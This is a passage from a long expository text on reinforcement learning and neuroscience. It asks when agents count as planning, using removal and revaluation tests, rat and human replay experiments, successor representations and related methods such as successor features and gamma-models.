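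The agent can't change how often the door opens, so only its choice of button matters. When k is 6, the left button gives a 35% chance of success and the right button gives 65%, so a perfect agent presses right. When k is 7, the left button gives 62% and the right button gives 38%, so it presses left. The investigator sees the agent switch at 7 and estimates the probability as 7/10. More pushes give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

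The proof only requires the agent to do well on a small set of goals like these. Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to achieve deeper goals, even though the agent always failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions.

Agents that only pursue immediate outcomes are an exception. Such an agent may know that pushing is the best way to open the door on the next step without knowing how often pushing works. A second theorem in the paper shows that nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be recovered from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal.

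*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the main result to agents that choose randomly and to environments they can only partly observe, as long as δ is below one half. A further result shows that much simpler goals are enough when the agent is deterministic.

In the proof for partly observed environments, an optimal agent can move at random after its first action because it has unlimited time to reach the door and make its pushes. Only the first choice depends on knowing the environment. Cifuentes notes that the result might no longer hold if agents also had to achieve their goals quickly.

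### Why encoding a model is not consulting it

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. The proof uses only the agent's action for each goal and history, so it can't distinguish agents that always act alike. One agent might simulate ten pushes of the door before choosing a button, while another might look up its choice in a table with the entries "k = 6, right" and "k = 7, left". The investigator would recover 0.7 from both, but in the second case only the investigator would have done any inference.

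One objection is that no agent could store such a table for every goal. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so the exponent itself grows exponentially. Ginsberg made a similar argument against universal plans. To achieve all these goals, an agent of realistic size would have to work out many of its answers when it needed them.

That is a good reason to suspect that very general agents consult their models, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Chapman's reply to Ginsberg also applies. An agent may be able to replace a huge table with a small procedure that uses the task's structure, without predicting each option's outcome.

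Recovering a model from an agent's behaviour is not enough to show that the agent consults one, and an investigator might also fail to recover a model that the agent does consult. This could happen if the agent has a good model but plans so badly that it achieves few goals. Qian and colleagues' language-model agents, for example, had access to a perfect simulator but often misread its predictions.

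### The removal test

The *removal test* is a more direct way to find out whether an agent consults its model. An investigator deletes the model after training, leaves the rest of the agent alone, and checks whether the agent's choices change.

If the model is a separate module with no other function, removing it from a trained agent is a clear test of whether the agent looks ahead when it acts. Deleting the model from a trained Dyna-Q agent leaves the value table intact, so the agent makes the same choices. Dreamer's actor would also make the same choices without the parts it needs only for training. Removing the sequence model would change the actor's behaviour, but this wouldn't show that the actor looks ahead, because the sequence model also serves as its memory.

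MuZero can't search beyond the current position without its dynamics function, so it would have to rely on its policy network. Hamrick and colleagues came close to testing this when they turned off search only for the final test, which lowered the median score by about 10 points. That figure probably understates the effect on individual choices. An agent can act differently and still get the same score, so a removal test should compare the actions themselves.

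The investigator also has to turn learning off. Dyna-Q makes its simulated updates between real actions, so deleting its model during training can change its next choice. For example, if it lost its model after its first trip left in the two-corridor task, both exits would still have a value of 0 when it returned to the start room, and it would have to pick at random.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* defines background planning as planning that doesn't immediately improve the agent's next decision. Dyna-Q doesn't always fit this definition, because the agent chooses which states to simulate at random and sometimes chooses the one it is in, which can improve its next decision.

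Some agents can't run without a model, and an investigator learns nothing about planning from a program that crashes. Replacing the model with something uninformative, as Weber and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent, is a better test.

A negative result can also mislead. Suppose an agent simulates both corridors and chooses the left one, but can fall back on a stored policy that also selects left. Deleting its model wouldn't change what it does. The investigator needs situations in which the stored policy and the model's predictions favour different actions, and can create them, for example, by changing the rewards after training.

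The test is much harder to apply to a single network with no separate model. The same weights may help the network recognise a box, predict where it will go and decide whether to push it. If an investigator deletes some of these weights and the agent plays badly, the deletion may have damaged its ability to recognise boxes. The investigator may also not know which weights to delete, since nobody designed any of them to be a model.

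A more precise approach is to change one internal representation and check whether the agent's behaviour changes in the way a particular plan or prediction would imply, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban network. Richens and colleagues warn that using such edits to prove that an agent has a world model can be circular because expecting the agent to adapt sensibly to an edit already assumes that it has a causal model. This is less of a problem for the influence reading, which requires only that changing a prediction changes the choice.

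### The case for a broader meaning

The best reason to count background planning as planning is that it may be most of what brains do with their models. The main evidence comes from *replay*, in which cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, reactivate sequences from past experience. *Awake replay* (2025), a review of rodent studies, found only marginal evidence that replay in awake animals helps them decide where to go next, as researchers have often assumed. It found more support for the idea that replay lets an animal learn offline from fictive experience and use what it learns to pursue goals later.

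Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) apply this broader sense of "planning" to people in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*. Mattar and Nathaniel Daw go further in a 2026 review. According to a summary in NeuroBriefs' *Planning in the Brain* (2026), they describe planning as a family of processes in which mental simulation serves learning. Simulating the options and then choosing one is just one of these processes, and perhaps not the most common. If they are right, a definition limited to the moment of choice would leave out much of what neuroscientists want to explain.

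Dyna-Q and a tree search can do the same calculation with the same model, so it seems arbitrary to call the calculation planning only if the agent discards the answer afterwards. Sutton and Barto describe a running Dyna-Q agent as "always reactive and always deliberative", which is a reasonable description of an agent that keeps revising its policy as its model changes.

These are good arguments for saying that an animal or a learning agent plans over the course of its life. They don't apply to a policy that has stopped learning and no longer has access to a model. The two value tables from the two-corridor task are identical, so an agent would act the same way with either. If we say it plans only when it uses the table computed from a model, then planning makes no difference to anything the agent does from now on.

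A claim that a trained agent plans should therefore mean at least that its predictions influence its present choices. The training reading describes the agent's history, and it would exclude the chess program with hand-written rules, which is clearly a planner. The encoding reading describes information that the agent may never use. Planning trained Dreamer's actor, but a claim that the actor plans when it acts would need separate evidence.

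Influence alone may still be too weak a standard. A thermostat could predict how warm the room will get if the heating stays on, and turn it off early to avoid overshooting. The prediction affects what the thermostat does, but it covers only one possible future. Most people would call this anticipation rather than planning, so the comparison reading is the safer standard for calling a trained agent a planner. Under that reading, a thermostat that predicted the temperature with the heating on and with it off, then chose whichever was closer to the target, would still be a planner, though a very limited one.

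## Can a sudden change of reward or layout tell the two apart?

A stored policy and a planner often make the same choices, but a change to the task can make them disagree. In a *revaluation test*, an investigator changes a reward or a transition after training, lets the agent discover the change away from the point of choice, and checks whether the agent's choices change at once. An agent that looks ahead should use the new information, while one that looks up a cached value should choose as before, because it computed that value before the change.

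Psychologists developed the test for animals, whose world models nobody can simply delete.

### Spoiling a rat's food

Sutton and Barto describe an early example, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then took the lever away, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some of the rats with a drug that causes nausea. By the third session, the injected rats had stopped eating the pellets. A day later, the experimenters put the lever back but disconnected it from the pellet dispenser. The injected rats pressed it significantly less than the others from the start, although pressing it had never made them sick.

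The final stage has to take place without pellets. If pressing still produced them, a rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, so even a rat that relied only on cached values would soon stop pressing.

The injected rats seem to have combined two facts they learned at different times: the lever produces pellets, and the pellets cause sickness. Psychologists, including Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, call behaviour *goal-directed* if it responds to this kind of devaluation and *habitual* if it doesn't. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that goal-directed behaviour should also change when the animal still wants the food but the action no longer produces it.

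Habits take time to form. In a follow-up experiment in 1982, Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded lever presses and others 500 before spoiling the pellets. Afterwards, the 100-press group pressed much less, while the 500-press group pressed about as much as before, or even slightly more.

In 2005, Daw and colleagues proposed an explanation in which the brain both searches a model and stores cached values, and relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Search makes better use of limited experience, because each new observation immediately affects the estimated value of every action that might lead to the observed state. But each step of search also introduces some error, which practice doesn't remove. Cached values take longer to learn but avoid this error, so the brain should come to rely on them after long training.

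The theory also fits two exceptions. Heavily trained rats still respond to devaluation if they have two actions that produce two different foods, which gives them less experience with each action. There is somewhat weaker evidence that devaluation also still affects their last action before the reward, such as going to the food tray, which takes less search to plan.

Brain damage can impair one kind of control and leave the other working. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, are insensitive to it even after moderate training.

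All this is good evidence that rats control their behaviour in at least two ways, but much weaker evidence that goal-directed rats plan at the moment of choice. Adams and Dickinson's rats had a day between the last injection and the test, and could have revised their stored values during that time.

### Three agents in two corridors

Suppose that room A's reward in the two-corridor task falls from 10 to 1. An experimenter starts each agent in corridor L, where it learns that going forward is now worth only 1. The experimenter then puts the agent back in the start room, where going right is still worth 3.6.

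| Agent | Value of going left, tested at once | Choice | Value of going left, after one simulated update of that action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table agent without a model | 9 | left | 9 (it can't simulate) | left |
| Decision-time planner | 0.9 | right | 0.9 | right |
| Background planner | 9 | left | 0.9 | right |

The decision-time planner computes the value of going left as 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 when it has to choose, so it goes right. The table agent looks up its old value of 9 and will keep going left until it has walked that way again. The background planner has a correct model and a correct value for the corridor, but its entry for going left from the start room is still 9, so it goes left if the experimenter tests it immediately. One simulated update lowers that entry to 0.9, and the planner then goes right.

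That calculation uses a step size of 1. With a step size of 0.1, each update removes only a tenth of the difference between the stored value and 0.9, so the agent needs eleven updates before it changes its choice. It may also update other actions in between if it picks which ones to update at random, as Dyna-Q does.

The test's main weakness is that an agent can pass it using either kind of planning. Passing shows that the agent used information about how its actions lead to outcomes at some point between the change and the choice, but it doesn't show when. Failing an immediate test counts against decision-time planning, as long as the agent had learned about the change. Failing after a long delay counts against background planning too. Adams's heavily trained rats therefore seem not to have used either kind for lever pressing, since the 1982 experiment closely followed the earlier procedure.

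A change of layout gives the same three results. If corridor L now leads to room B and corridor R to room A, the decision-time planner immediately switches to going right, and the background planner switches after it has updated its values. The layout test is useful because an agent with a successor representation, which stores predictions of future visits to each state, can adapt to some changes of reward without planning.

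### A small revaluation on every trial

A single devaluation gives one result per animal. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) used the *two-step task*, in which values keep changing. Seventeen adults played 201 rounds in a brain scanner. In each round, they chose between two symbols, and their choice took them to one of two second screens. Each symbol led to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other screen 30% of the time. They then made a second choice, which could pay money. The chance of payment for each option on the second screens drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

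The rounds with an unusual transition are the most informative. Suppose someone chooses symbol 1, lands on the screen that usually follows symbol 2, and wins. Simple reinforcement favours choosing symbol 1 again, because it led to a win. A person who uses the transition probabilities should become more likely to choose symbol 2. For example, if the win raises the value of that screen from 0.5 to 0.6, and the other screen stays at 0.5, then

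value of symbol 1 = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of symbol 2 = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

People's choices showed both patterns. The researchers fitted a mathematical model that mixed the two kinds of value, and the median person weighted model-based values at 39% and model-free values at 61%. The middle half of people weighted model-based values between 29% and 59%.

A person could do the calculation above immediately after winning, store a higher value for symbol 2, and look it up in the next round, so the 39% doesn't measure the amount of decision-time planning. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* points out that choices in the standard task can't distinguish this from planning ahead. In that paper's experiment, people's ratings of the options showed signs of this backward-looking update, but their choices did not.

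The brain scans in the 2011 study raised a similar possibility. Signals in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with purely model-free learning, also reflected model-based values. Daw and colleagues suggested that a model might help train a stored policy, which could later select the actions that planning had favored without further planning.

### Does rest change what people choose?

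If people plan in the background, giving them time between the change and the test should help them adapt. Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, tested this in experiments with students.

Participants first learned that option A led to one screen and option B to another. They then made choices on the first screen only, where A paid 2 cents and B paid 1, and soon preferred A. Next, they played only the second screens. The screen after B paid up to 25 cents, and the screen after A paid at most 2. Finally, they returned to the first screen and made ten choices without seeing their earnings.

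To make planning harder, the researchers had some participants count high-pitched tones at certain stages.

| Experiment | Condition | Chose B at first | Chose B in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tones | 12% | 56% |
| 1 | Tones while learning the new rewards | 11% | 41% |
| 3 | Tones while learning, then tested at once | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | Tones while learning, then three minutes' rest | 11% | 54% |
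| 4B | No tones | 10% | 46% |
| 4B | Tones during the final test | 8% | 48% |

Counting tones while learning the new rewards made people less likely to switch to B. Listening quietly to piano music for three minutes removed most of this effect, although the music gave them no new information about the task. Counting tones during the test made no detectable difference.

This fits background planning better than decision-time planning. If people planned at decision time, a distracting task should do the most harm while they are choosing, because looking ahead takes mental effort. The researchers also simulated the experiment with Dyna, giving the agent fewer replayed steps to represent distraction, and got a similar pattern.

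Another possible explanation is that people who counted tones learned the new rewards less well. In Experiment 1, they chose the better option 70% of the time, compared with 84% for the others. Experiment 2 makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. With 50 learning trials instead of 30, people who counted tones still learned the rewards less well, but they switched to B about as often as the others.

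The final test paid only for the choice on the first screen, so A was still the better option. A decision-time planner that understood this would have stayed with A, and people who switched may have been planning two steps ahead by mistake. Participants in Experiment 4B were told that later choices wouldn't affect their earnings, and many still switched. Gershman and colleagues accept that more elaborate accounts of decision-time planning could explain their results. The lack of an effect during the test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people may be able to look one screen ahead while counting tones.

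Momennejad and colleagues looked for the replay itself by scanning the brains of 24 people as they played thieves searching buildings for money. The participants learned a two-step task, then revisited only its second stage, where the rewards had changed in half of the blocks. This relearning included three 30-second rests. Finally, the participants made four choices from the starting point without feedback.

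A picture of a face marked the starting point and pictures of scenes marked the later locations, or the other way round. If a person had recently seen only scenes, but their brain activity during a rest resembled the response to faces, this suggested that they were thinking about the starting point. The researchers ignored the first ten seconds of each rest to avoid picking up leftover activity from the task.

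People with more of this activity changed their choices more when the rewards had changed, with a correlation of 0.54. In control blocks, where the average rewards stayed the same, the correlation was −0.13. The researchers stress that a correlation can't show that replay caused the change, and their scans were too slow to reveal the order of any replayed steps. The correlation came mainly from blocks with noisy rewards. The researchers suggest that when rewards weren't noisy, people may have found it easy enough to replan while doing the task.

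### Which memories are worth replaying?

A brain that plans during rest has far more memories than it can replay. *Exploring replay* (2025) describes a theory by Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw of which ones it should choose. Each replayed step updates the stored value of one action, as in Dyna. Its priority is

priority = gain × need.

*Gain* is how much more reward the agent would get from a state by changing its policy there after the update. *Need* reflects how soon and how often the agent expects to visit that state.

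In the two-corridor task, after room A's reward falls to 1, updating "left from the start room" makes the agent go right. It then expects 3.6, whereas going left would really have earned 0.9, so the gain is 2.7. Updating "forward from corridor R" changes nothing, so its gain is 0.

Prioritized sweeping would also put "left from the start room" first, because its value changes by 8.1. The two rules could disagree if room A's reward rose to 20 instead. The value of going left would change by 9, so prioritized sweeping would give it a high priority. In Mattar and Daw's theory, the gain would be 0 for an agent that always takes the best action, because it was already going left.

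Under this theory, a rest before a revaluation test is especially likely to confound the result, because a background planner could use the rest to make the update it needs to pass. That update is the one that most improves its future choices, so a brain that prioritizes replay by this benefit should replay it early.

The same rule can favour looking ahead just before a choice, because need is high for states the agent is about to reach. Decision-time planning is then a special case of choosing which values to update. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports some evidence of this in people. Just before a choice, rapid replay of possible future paths increased when planning was more useful. After people saw the result, replay favoured paths they had recently visited less often, which suggests that it helped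 to preserve memories and that replay during a rest is not always planning.

### Controls for living subjects

The simplest control is to test the subject immediately after it learns about the change. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that an agent that relies on offline replay can match a decision-time planner if it has enough time. With too little time, or in a truly new situation, the replay agent does no better than an ordinary model-free learner.

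Testing immediately doesn't fully solve the problem, because the subject may revise its values while learning about the change. In the two-corridor task, the background planner could update the start room's value before leaving corridor L. Momennejad and colleagues note that people may also work out the consequences of new information when they first encounter it.

An experimenter can add a competing task that starts during relearning, continues through any rest, and stops before the test. This should harm background planning more than decision-time planning. The experimenter also has to check that the subject still learned the new reward, because neither kind of planning can use information the subject doesn't have. A competing task during the test should instead harm decision-time planning more, which is why Gershman and colleagues' fourth pair of experiments was useful.

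Varying the length of the rest gives another clue. If subjects choose better after a longer rest, even though they learn nothing new and have the same amount of time to choose, they probably did some of the planning during the rest.

### What a frozen network can show

Software agents allow a stricter control because an investigator can freeze the network's weights after training. This turns learning off, as in the removal test.

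But a network with frozen weights may have no way to learn about the change. A frozen MuZero agent that had learned the two-corridor task would still predict a reward of 10 in room A, so its search would send it left and it would fail the test despite being a decision-time planner. If the model is a separate component, the investigator can edit its reward prediction directly. Otherwise, the new information has to reach the network through its observations or its memory.

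Suppose the network's input includes two numbers, a and b, giving the current rewards in rooms A and B. When a falls from 10 to 1 and b stays at 4, the network immediately goes right. This shows that its choice depends on the current rewards, not just on a fixed value for each exit, but it doesn't show that the network predicted where either exit leads.

A policy that receives its rewards or goal as an input has usually trained on many different rewards or goals, so it may have practised the exact case that the investigator considers new. It could then have stored the answer "when a is 1 and b is 4, go right", just as the table agent stores its values.

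A network that never saw that pair of numbers in training can't have memorised the answer, but it could still choose correctly without representing the corridors. Both rooms are two steps from the start, so the rule "go left if a is greater than b" always gives the right choice, and the network could learn it from other pairs.

A better test would include cases where the simple rule fails. If room A's reward is 10 but the room is eleven steps away, it is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 10 ≈ 3.5 at the start, slightly less than the 3.6 for room B. A network that only compares a and b would go left, while an accurate planner would go right. But a network that trained on corridors of many lengths might pass the test without planning, by using a learned formula that combines reward and distance. And a network that fails might plan in a reasonable way that doesn't work in corridors longer than any it has seen.

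A recurrent network can also carry information from one step to the next in its memory, even when its weights are frozen. It could store a value for the start room and revise it while still in corridor L, which would be something like background planning. The investigator can prevent this by clearing the memory and revealing the new reward only when the network has to choose.

If the network still passes, it must have used the new reward while choosing. It might have predicted and compared outcomes, or applied a rule that leads directly from the input to an action. When both methods give the same choices, the investigator has to look inside the network to tell which it used.

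## Does a successor representation plan?

A *successor representation* is a stored set of predictions about which states an agent will visit. It doesn't include rewards, so the agent combines the predictions with what it currently knows about rewards each time it chooses. The agent can therefore pass some revaluation tests immediately, without simulating any steps.

Dayan (1993) introduced the successor representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* as a way to help agents generalise. He argued that states with similar successors should have similar representations, so that an agent that learns the value of one state can make a good guess about the value of another like it.

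### What the agent stores

Let M(s,s') be the expected number of visits to state s' by an agent that starts in s and follows its current policy. A visit k steps ahead counts for γᵏ, and the starting state itself counts as one visit. If r(s') is the reward for entering s', then

V(s) = Σ M(s,s') r(s'),

where the sum runs over every state s'. This V(s) includes the reward for arriving in s, so it equals the value of an action that always leads to s.

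In the two-corridor task, an agent that goes left and then forward has this table:

| From | Start room | Corridor L | Corridor R | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start room | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Corridor L | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Corridor R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Room A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Room B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent with a one-step model can compute the table directly. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the current policy. Then P² gives the probabilities for two steps, P³ for three, and so on. Adding them up with discounts gives

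M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where I, the identity matrix, counts the starting state. This is the matrix version of the familiar sum 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x).

The agent can also learn M from real steps without ever knowing P. After moving from s to s', it updates the whole row for s:

M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s',·) − M(s,·)]

Here 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for state s and 0 everywhere else. This update is *temporal-difference learning*, which also underlies Q-learning, with visits in place of rewards. Suppose each state at first predicts only itself, and α = 1. Corridor L's entry for room A reaches 0.9 on the first trip to the left, but the start room's entry for room A reaches 0.81 only on the second.

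To choose between actions, the agent can store a row for each action instead of each state. If the count begins with the state the action leads to, "left" stores 1 for corridor L and 0.9 for room A, and "right" stores 1 for corridor R and 0.9 for room B. The agent then computes

value of left = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

value of right = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses a closely related version, which counts future uses of each action in each state. With either version, the agent needs only one multiplication per entry when it chooses, however far ahead the rewards are. However, M takes more memory than a table of state values. With 1,000 states, M has a million entries, while the table has 1,000.

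### Three changes to the corridors

When room A's reward falls from 10 to 1 and the agent finds out in corridor L, it changes one stored number, the reward for entering room A, and leaves both rows unchanged. Back in the start room, going left is now worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent immediately goes right.

Suppose the rewards are restored and the ends of the corridors are swapped, so that corridor L leads to room B and corridor R to room A. The agent learns this by starting several times in each corridor, but never in the start room. Back in the start room, its row for "left" still has 0.9 for room A, so it goes left and gets 4. The agent had already learned that corridor L leads to room B, but its row for "left" couldn't change until it walked from the start room into the corridor again. If α = 1, this trip corrects the row. The row for "right" still predicts room B, so both exits now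 seem to be worth 3.6 and the agent has to guess.

Storing rows for states would help in this small task, because the agent could use a one-step model to predict that left leads to corridor L, then read that corridor's updated row. But in a longer maze the swap might happen several rooms further on, and the rows for the rooms in between would still be out of date.

A third kind of failure can occur even when the layout stays the same. Suppose the side door from the rollout example leads to room C, which has always been empty, so the agent has always gone forward to room B. If the agent then starts from corridor R and finds a reward of 20 in room C, going right and through the door is worth 18. But the row for "right" counts visits under the old policy, which never used the door. Its entry for room C is 0, so the agent still values going right at 3.6 and goes left for 9.

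A successor representation therefore copes with a new reward only if the agent's old choices further along the route are still good ones.

### Updating the predictions by replay

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* tested three versions of the successor representation in simulated mazes, two of them based on Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. *SR-TD* learns its table from real steps. *SR-MB* learns a one-step model and recomputes the table from it before each decision. *SR-Dyna* remembers real steps and replays them between decisions, updating the table's rows as if its next action would be the one that now looks best.

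| Agent | A reward appears | A barrier blocks the usual path | A larger reward changes the best later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-TD | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| SR-MB | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| SR-Dyna, too little replay | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| SR-Dyna, enough replay | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Dyna-Q, too little replay | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Dyna-Q, enough replay | Pass | Pass | Pass |

SR-MB fails the last test because it recomputes its table for the policy it has followed in the past. The researchers chose this restriction because they assumed that the brain predicts states before it evaluates them, so rewards can't influence which actions the predictions are based on.

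SR-Dyna had 10,000 replayed steps to adjust to the larger reward. With too little replay, SR-Dyna still passes the first test, while Dyna-Q fails all three. An experimenter could therefore tell the two algorithms apart by keeping a subject too busy to replay anything and then changing a reward.

### Do people do this?

Two experiments published in 2017 looked for the same pattern of successes and failures in people. In the first, 58 participants each played 20 short games in which they watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. They then rated which starting picture they preferred. Next, they saw only the middle and final pictures. In some games the two final rewards had switched places, and in others each middle picture now led to the other final picture. Both changes had the same effect on what each starting picture was worth. Finally, participants rated their preference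 again, with up to 20 seconds to answer.

A planner with a one-step model should adapt equally well to changed rewards and changed links between pictures, and an agent with only cached values should adapt to neither. Participants changed their preferences more after the rewards changed than after the links did, and they took longer to answer after the links changed. They still adapted somewhat to changed links, which a pure successor representation can't do without replay or fresh experience of the starting picture.

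People may find links harder to relearn than rewards, but that can't explain the whole pattern. The second experiment, an online game in which participants chose their way through a castle, tested this explanation by adding a version of the side-door problem. In this version, participants learned about a new reward that made a different second choice best. The odds that they switched to the better first choice were about half as high as after an ordinary change of reward. A change of links gave a similar result.

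The researchers explained both experiments with a mixture of a successor representation and model-based planning. The mixture fit the first experiment well, but that isn't strong evidence for it, because it had two adjustable parameters and only three average scores to match. The difference between the conditions is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show when people did the extra computation, because a little replay after the change could produce the same partial adaptation as planning during the final choice.

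*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* tested 130 low-risk drinkers on the three kinds of change and simulated several alternative explanations. These included a planner that learns rewards three times as fast as transitions, and a successor representation for an agent that moves at random. In the side-door example, this successor representation's row for "right" would have 0.45 for room B and 0.45 for room C. Once room C holds 20, going right would be worth 0.45 × 4 + 0.45 × 20 = 10.8, so the agent would correctly go right.

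According to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, researchers have often assumed that people learn such predictions by one-step temporal-difference updates, but whether they do remains unknown.

### Successor features

A table with an entry for every pair of states is impossible in most realistic tasks. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced states with a short list of features, φ, that describe what happens at each step. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

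reward = φ · w

For a robot that collects objects, the features could record which type of object it has just picked up, and w would hold the reward for each type. The agent learns *successor features*, ψ(s,a), the discounted total of each feature that it expects to accumulate after taking action a in state s. The value of the action is then ψ(s,a) · w. When the rewards change, the agent only has to learn the new w.

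In the two-corridor task, the features could be "entered room A" and "entered room B". For going left, the agent would store 0.9 and 0, so with w = (10, 4), going left would be worth 9.

Successor features still assume a fixed policy, so Barreto and colleagues let the agent store them for several policies. In each state, it evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

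chosen action = the a that maximises maxᵢ ψᵢ(s,a) · w

This is called *generalised policy improvement*, and it extends the policy improvement theorem behind rollouts. If the values are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. It can be better than all of them because the agent can follow different policies in different states. If each stored value is wrong by at most ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ is 0.9.

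This solves the side-door problem if one of the stored policies uses the door. That policy's features for "right" would include a visit to room C, so the agent would compute a value of 18. If no stored policy uses the door, the agent will still miss the reward. A second theorem in the paper limits how much the agent can lose on a new task, and the limit is tighter when the new task's w is close to that of a task the agent has already solved.

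Barreto and colleagues tested this in a simulated four-room building, where the agent collected good objects, avoided bad ones and headed for a goal. The rewards changed every 20,000 steps, which made 250 tasks in all. The agent earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another test, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also got better at reaching the other 8. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extended the guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly.

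### Predicting many steps in one jump

Counting visits to states is difficult when the states come from cameras and robot joints, because the agent may never see exactly the same state twice. A *gamma-model*, also called a *geometric horizon model*, instead generates examples of states the agent might reach. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta et al., 2026) explains it with an imaginary process that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. The model predicts the agent's state when the process stops. The value of an action is the average reward over those stopping points, divided by 1 − γ.

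In the two-corridor task, an agent that goes left stops in corridor L with probability 0.1 and in room A with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Otherwise the episode ends first. The average reward is 0.09 × 10 = 0.9, and dividing by 0.1 gives the usual value of 9. The model can generate a distant state directly, without generating the states on the way, so errors don't build up along a rollout. But it learns partly from its own predictions, which can introduce other errors during training.

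An agent can use such a model in either way. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes using the generated states to compute targets for a value function, which is background planning. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model only in training. Its policy learns to reach goals by imitating recorded trips, most of them short. The model generates places that the agent could reach by joining parts of different trips, and the policy trains on these as extra goals. This raised average success from 31% to 79% in simple navigation tasks and from 13% to 52% in harder manipulation tasks.

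Farebrother and colleagues use their model at decision time. Their agent has many stored policies, each aimed at a different subgoal. It proposes 256 or 1,024 sequences of subgoals, predicts where each policy in a sequence would take it, and scores the results. It then starts on the best sequence and can replan later. On tasks where a robot arm moves four cubes, policies learned by imitation succeeded 0% of the time alone and 76% with this planner. In the largest maze, the same kind of policy improved only from 0% to 3%, while a stronger kind improved from 42% to 79%.

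The planner has a setting for how soon the agent switches from one policy to the next. The method becomes model predictive control if the agent switches after every step, and generalised policy improvement if it takes one action and then commits to a single policy. On long tasks, planning with sequences of policies gave a relative improvement of 89% over generalised policy improvement and 201% over planning one action at a time.

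*Forward-backward representations*, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, avoid the search over policies altogether. They approximate the successor representation with two networks. The forward network, F, describes where an action leads under a policy labelled z. The backward network, B, describes the state the agent reaches. If ρ(s') is the share of state s' in some reference data, then

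M(s,a,s') ≈ F(s,a,z) · B(s') × ρ(s').

Multiplying by the reward and adding up over states gives

value of an action ≈ F(s,a,z) · (average of r(s')B(s') over the data).

The average in brackets is a list of numbers that summarises the reward function, and the method also uses it as the policy's label z. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), the agent turns a new reward into z and then takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z) · z. Without this link between rewards and policies, finding the best policy could require a search that takes a lot of computation at test time, according to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

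A well-trained agent of this kind can pass the side-door test, because the new reward gives a new z, and F then predicts the results of a policy that uses the door. But it would go the wrong way after the corridors swapped ends, because both networks still reflect the old layout.

### Why the label is disputed

Researchers who build these agents don't usually say that the agents plan. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes them as producing policies for any reward "with no extra training or planning", and *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) includes a similar condition in its definition of the problem. Barreto and colleagues, however, had earlier written that choosing among stored policies corresponds in some sense to "planning at a higher level of temporal abstraction".

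Using a successor representation can reasonably be called planning. The agent compares its options by where they lead, and it can use a reward it learned about a moment ago. It relies on stored predictions about the future, but so does a search that stops after a few steps and uses a value function to estimate the rest. The settings in Farebrother and colleagues' planner also make it hard to draw an exact line between choosing a policy and planning.

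The side-door failure doesn't count strongly against this view either. Rollout programs have the same weakness, and they are clearly decision-time planners.

The swapped corridors are a better reason for doubt. A rollout program with an updated model would immediately predict that left now leads to room B, but the successor representation can't, because it stores only totals computed earlier over the whole route. An entry of 0.9 might mean a certain visit on the second step or a 90% chance of a visit on the first. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes this as caching the answers to certain queries, so that retrieving them takes little computation but the agent is less able to answer others.

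The information about single steps isn't always lost. With an exact table, an investigator can rearrange the earlier formula to get

P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ,

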